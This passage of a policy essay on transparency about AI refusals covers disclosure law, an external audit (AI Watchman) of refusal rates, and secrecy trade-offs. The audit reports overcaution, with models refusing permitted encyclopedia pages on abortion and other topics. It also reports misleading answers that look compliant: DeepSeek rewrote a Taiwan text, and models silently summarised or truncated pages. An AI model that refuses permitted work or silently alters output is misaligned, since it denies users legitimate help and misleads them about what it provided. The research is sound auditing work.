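| The rule | Terms must explain restrictions | Terms must cover any restriction the service enforces | General restrictions on use, at release; framework for catastrophic risks |
| A change to the rule | Service must tell users about significant changes | Service must change its terms before relying on a new restriction | Material changes to the framework, with a justification |
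| The reason for a refusal | Statement of reasons for removed posts and suspended accounts | Not part of this duty | None |
| Error rates | Accuracy indicators for automated moderation | Not part of this duty | None |
| Does it reach a chatbot's refusals? | Partly for ChatGPT's search; unsettled for chat | No | Only through general rules at release and catastrophic-risk safeguards |

### How free speech limits compelled disclosure

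An American legislature trying to fill these gaps would have to choose carefully what it made companies disclose, because requiring a company to publish something compels it to speak. California ran into this problem with AB 587, a 2022 law on social media. The law required companies with revenue of at least $100 million to send the state their terms twice a year, with a description of any changes. They also had to report whether and how those terms defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. For each kind, they had to report how many posts they flagged, what action they took, and how many appeals users made and won.

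The company that owns X, formerly Twitter, sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith wrote for a federal appeals court that requiring the reports on content categories probably violated the First Amendment. A company's existing terms may be commercial speech, which governments can regulate fairly freely. But a report on what the company considers hate speech or misinformation conveys its opinion on a "politically fraught" subject. The state therefore had to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and it did not argue that the law met that test.

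Smith described two less intrusive ways to inform the public. A company could disclose whether it moderates a category without having to define it, or publish a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. He did not promise that either would be constitutional.

The court left open whether California could require companies to submit their terms and describe changes to them. The two sides then settled, and a final judgment in March 2025 permanently blocked the category reports, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out*. A spokesperson for the attorney general told Courthouse News that the state would enforce the rest of the law. Companies therefore still had to disclose their terms and any changes to them. They did not have to report figures on successful appeals, the closest thing in the law to an error rate, because California had tied those figures to the six contested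 categories.

Other courts may be more willing to uphold disclosure laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed X's challenge to a state law that requires platforms to disclose how they handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026) quotes his view that the law only makes companies "speak truthfully about their offerings".

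A case about AI is now before the appeals court that decided *X Corp.* Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a trial judge refused to block the law in March 2026, partly because the summaries help people compare products. He also warned that xAI might still win. In July, the Knight Institute urged the appeals court in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief to recognize the public's need for such information.

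Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product instead of judgments on contested issues. A law that made a company publish how often it refuses requests that its own policy allows would fit this advice fairly well. If the law required separate figures on abortion and extremism, the company could argue that it faced the same problem as X.

### An audit from outside

Outsiders can also measure refusals without the company's help. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system they built to send the same requests to several models repeatedly. They started with 421 topics in 52 categories. Most topics came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 20 were topics that researchers had found were heavily censored on the Chinese web. For each topic they collected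 up to ten Wikipedia pages, 3,121 in all, and froze the text so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

To test a model, the system sends it the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page, then looks for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat" that signal a refusal. A full round takes about ten days and runs every two weeks. The researchers also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation filter every week and tested the Chinese model DeepSeek in English and Chinese.

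| System | Pages refused or flagged | Category most affected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | US political figures |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | Chinese sensitive topics |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | Chinese sensitive topics |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | Chinese sensitive topics |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | Politics and government |

Results vary widely within the averages. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on Chinese sensitive topics, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. OpenAI's filter cited violence for 81.5% of the pages it flagged, including one on Joe Biden's family that described the car crash in which his first wife and daughter died.

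GPT-4.1's figure should be read with some caution, because about 70% of its refusals cited the length of the text. The researchers retried these pages with only the first 19,000 characters and counted a refusal if the model still declined. Length is also a doubtful explanation, because GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length, but repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

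Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate in the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%, as it began refusing "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1 reached 30% in the same category about a week later. OpenAI had not announced any policy change on abortion.

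Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by repeating some requests 100 times on GPT-4.1:

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88, and the other 12 answers also failed to comply |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

They concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased.

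### Why a sudden rise doesn't prove a decision

The Texas legislature passed a bill on 3 September that let private citizens sue people who distribute abortion pills, and ceasefire talks over Gaza were in the news in late August. Dai and colleagues raise the possibility that OpenAI responded to these events but say they can only speculate, and there are good reasons to be even more cautious.

The samples are small. The Israel topic had at most ten pages, so the jump from 20% to 60% means at most four more refusals, and the researchers describe no repeat tests for it. GPT-5's change on abortion came from two pages.

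Models also give different answers to the same request. During the study, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused the same text for 173 of the pages. If a model refuses a certain page one time in five, it has about a one-in-three chance of repeating that page in five consecutive rounds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). When it refuses in the sixth, an auditor sees what looks like a new restriction, although nothing has changed. Across 52 categories and several systems, some refusal rates will jump by chance, and an auditor can usually find a news story that seems to explain the jump, because topics such as Israel and abortion are often in the news.

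The repeats on abortion deal with much of this problem. They are strong evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages in September, but they all came after the rise, and without 100 repeats from August it is harder to say how much had changed.

Even if the change is real, OpenAI might have caused it by accident while updating a model for other reasons. GPT-5's explanation for one refusal cited "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which would also fit a stricter rule on medical instructions in general. Models' explanations are unreliable, but an auditor could test this one by trying pages about other drugs. If the model also began refusing those in September, the Texas bill would look much less relevant.

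Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly tests of DeepSeek and the two GPT models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Repeating every request 100 times would give better evidence but raise the cost to more than $1 million. A cheaper plan is to repeat only the requests whose results have just changed, plus a fixed sample of others for comparison. Comparable public tracking of the models released in 2026 is hard to find, so unannounced changes to them could easily go unnoticed.

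### Partial answers

The published refusal rates leave out answers that only appear to comply. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 often offered a summary or left out graphic passages. Sometimes a model agreed to repeat the whole page, then stopped partway through.

A program that searches for "I can't repeat" misses most of these answers. The researchers built other software to find them, but they had to check hundreds of responses by hand and left the software out of the regular audit. GPT-5's lower rate therefore means that it openly refused less often than GPT-4.1, but it may have withheld just as much in other ways.

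Omissions are easiest to detect when a model is asked to repeat a text, because an auditor can compare the answer with the original. They are harder to detect in answers to ordinary questions, which have no original. If a chemistry student asks how a reaction works and the model leaves out a step, she won't notice, because only someone who already knows the chemistry would.

A company can fix most of this by training the model to state what it has left out. A short note such as "I've omitted the quantities" lets the student ask her teacher for them.

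### What can a company reasonably keep secret?

The main argument against disclosure is that it helps people evade the safeguards. A scammer could learn some of how a filter works by trial and error, but each blocked attempt puts his account at risk. If the company publishes the details, he can learn them without that risk.

This is a strong argument for hiding the detection method, but it gives little reason to hide the category, because scammers already know that AI companies forbid scams. Anthropic roughly followed this distinction with its cryptanalysis ban, which it announced without explaining how the classifier works.

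By the same reasoning, a company could publish the share of permitted requests that its filters block in each category, but give only auditors the share of violations they miss. The first figure is nearly useless to a scammer, but the second is more sensitive, especially if it is broken down by subject, because the breakdown would show him which filter is weakest.

Explaining individual refusals is harder, because a scammer who is told that the model classed his message as fraud learns which filter to work around. The DSA lets services skip the statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. An AI company could likewise stop explaining refusals to an account that sends 500 nearly identical messages about parcels, but it should still give a reason to the landlord, who sent only one message.

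Secrecy works best when the attacker doesn't know that the model has held something back, because he may waste weeks on a flawed answer instead of trying again. But an honest researcher whom the classifier flags by mistake will waste the same weeks. Anthropic dropped its plan to silently limit Fable 5 on some AI development work after researchers objected to this. When real violations are rare, most people who receive such answers will be innocent, so a company would need very good evidence about its false positives to justify the practice.

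Sometimes announcing a refusal category would itself reveal dangerous information. Suppose a model finds a way to unlock a common brand of hotel door. A public ban on questions about that lock would alert thieves to the flaw. The company could restrict the model at once, tell the manufacturer, and announce the category when hotels have replaced the locks. Similarly, security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The company should set the announcement date at the start, because otherwise it could keep the category secret indefinitely. This approach suits dangers that someone can fix, but there may never be a safe date to explain how a filter for biological weapons works.

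SB 53 contains a rule that is useful in the meantime. A developer may redact its published documents to protect public safety, security or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers at least know that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was genuine.

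Someone outside the company also has to be able to see what it redacts. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so residents can't see whether officials acted on them. The DSA is more open, allowing approved researchers to request a company's internal data to study risks to society and publish what they find. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that these access rules will apply to ChatGPT, and that one group is already using them to study Google's AI-written search summaries.

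A researcher with this kind of access could establish much more than AI Watchman did. OpenAI's records from late August 2025 might contain a dated entry for a change to how its models handle abortion or medical instructions, with a reason and a name. If so, the researcher could report that the change was deliberate without revealing how any filter works. If there were no entry, OpenAI would probably want to know why its models had started refusing an encyclopedia article.
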